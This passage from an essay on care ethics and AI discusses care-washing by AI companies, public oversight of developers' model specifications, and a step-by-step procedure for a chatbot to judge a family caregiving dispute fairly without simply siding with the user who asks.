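According to Tang, who spoke next, Tronto closed by asking, "Can Civic AI resist the demands of wealth-care?" By *wealth-care* she means, roughly, a society's efforts to look after wealth instead of people. Tang answered with the results of an online deliberation in which hundreds of AI agents each represented a real person's views. The agents concluded that AI needed publicly available computing power, open-source software and data that people can take with them.

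Those things might help, but the list doesn't show that anyone will get them. The method is also weaker than the assembly's because people's agents do the listening for them, so a retired teacher doesn't hear the fraud victim's story that may have changed her mind.

The FAQ's better answer is that governments could refuse to buy systems that nobody can audit, and could require companies to let users leave without losing their contacts. These measures depend on governments standing up to companies rather than on companies being kind, so they move Tronto's question from companies to politics without settling it.

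### Care-washing and the developers' documents

AI companies have also begun to describe their products in terms of care. In *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*, Green, Macaskill and Steffeney point to the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. In it, they say, Anthropic asks its chatbot, Claude, to show genuine care and to attend to users' wellbeing, autonomy and dignity. They call it *care-washing* when a company uses such language to disguise self-serving actions.

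Critics distrust companies' attempts to build caring AI for two main reasons. Companies profit when people keep using their products, but caring for a lonely person often means discouraging them from relying on a chatbot. Companies also gain from data about people's health and behaviour, which is especially sensitive in a clinic or care home. Green and colleagues add that mostly male-dominated companies are borrowing the moral authority of caregivers, many of them women, while doing little for those caregivers.

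Critics can hold a company to a promise it makes publicly. In a podcast about their project, Green and Tang discuss "model specs", documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec in which developers set out how their models should behave. Tang treats these documents as public pledges, for instance not to flatter someone into self-harm. If a company promises to look after its users, researchers can test whether its chatbot does so.

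A company's wish to make money doesn't prove that its care is fake. Airlines want to make money too, and they mostly get people home safely, partly because independent investigators examine crashes and regulators can ground planes. Green and colleagues want minimum standards and independent oversight for AI, so they would probably accept this argument if someone outside the company did the checking. A good test would be whether a company makes its chatbot less flattering even if people then use it less, since the *Science* experiments found that people are more willing to return to a chatbot that agrees with them.

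A developer's document that tells a model to care about its users is closer to Noddings and Slote, who look for care in the carer's motives, than to Tronto. Rules requiring the model to be honest and to consider people outside the conversation would help Maya's brother more, but they aren't specific to care ethics, since a Kantian could write the same rules. For Tronto, the document would also need to give the people it affects a way to change it. Civic AI suggests that developers commit in advance to adopting a citizens' assembly's code of conduct, provided the process meets agreed standards. Without some arrangement like this, the document may be an excellent account of how the company intends to treat people, but the company remains the judge of how well it has cared.

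| Design | Whom it should care for | Who checks | What happens on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exoskeleton | The patient | The nurse and the patient | The nurse stops |
| Villegas‑Galaviz and Martin's four ideas | Everyone an automated decision affects | The firm, after hearing those people | The firm reconsiders |
| Misselhorn's avatar | Its user | The user | The user overrides it, or it switches itself off |
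| Civic AI | A community | The community | People demand repair or shut it down |
| Developers' documents | Mainly users | Mainly the company | The company changes the model or the document |

Maya's brother isn't the chatbot's patient or user, and he may not belong to any community that controls it. Villegas‑Galaviz and Martin would give him a hearing, but the company behind the chatbot doesn't know he exists, whereas Amazon knew who its drivers were. Any protection he gets will therefore have to come from how the chatbot handles Maya's question.

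### A procedure for Maya's case

The following procedure combines the most useful parts of these designs with the tests from earlier sections. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | What the chatbot does for Maya | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Looks for urgent needs, starting with who will be with her father next week | Care |
| 2. Ask | Finds out how she is, and what has been happening to her brother | Care |
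| 3. Represent the absent party | Works out which unknown facts about her brother could change the verdict | Both |
| 4. Swap the narrator | Judges the same facts as if her brother had asked | Impartial justice |
| 5. Answer | Gives a verdict it could give to either of them, and advice that suits Maya | Justice for the verdict, care for the advice |
| 6. Invite correction | Asks her to come back once she has spoken to him | Care |

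If nobody is going to be with Maya's father tomorrow, the chatbot should help her find someone before it discusses blame. It should then ask her a few questions, though a quarrel about washing-up might not need any.

In the third step, the chatbot should consider different possibilities rather than write a speech for her brother. Perhaps he has lost his job or been ill, or Maya had promised to carry on until the summer. If one of these would change the verdict, the chatbot should ask about it. "Has anything changed for him lately?" covers several at once. If Maya doesn't know, the chatbot should make its verdict depend on the answer.

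When making the swap, the chatbot should keep all the facts the same, including the gaps, and change only who is asking. Ideally, it should do this in a separate conversation so that the first verdict can't influence the second. If the verdict changes with the narrator, the chatbot should tell Maya that the case is too close for it to judge.

If the verdicts match, the chatbot probably isn't favouring Maya just because she asked. Both verdicts could still be wrong, because a job loss that Maya never mentioned is missing from both versions. Neither the swap nor the third step can replace the other, since a chatbot could also learn all about the brother and still take Maya's side.

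Suppose Maya says that she is exhausted, that she told her brother on Sunday and stopped on Monday, and that she doesn't know how he has been. The chatbot might reply that she was entitled to stop but, from what she has said, should have given him more notice unless she couldn't manage another week. It should add that he may see it differently. It could then help her find someone to sit with her father for a few days, and suggest that she ring her brother and ask how he is before she explains herself.

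When Maya does, she may learn about the job. If she tells the chatbot, it should reconsider its verdict and advice. Her brother may also want to give his own account. If he does, and Maya agrees, they should start a new conversation in which the chatbot hears from both of them before it says anything about who was wrong.
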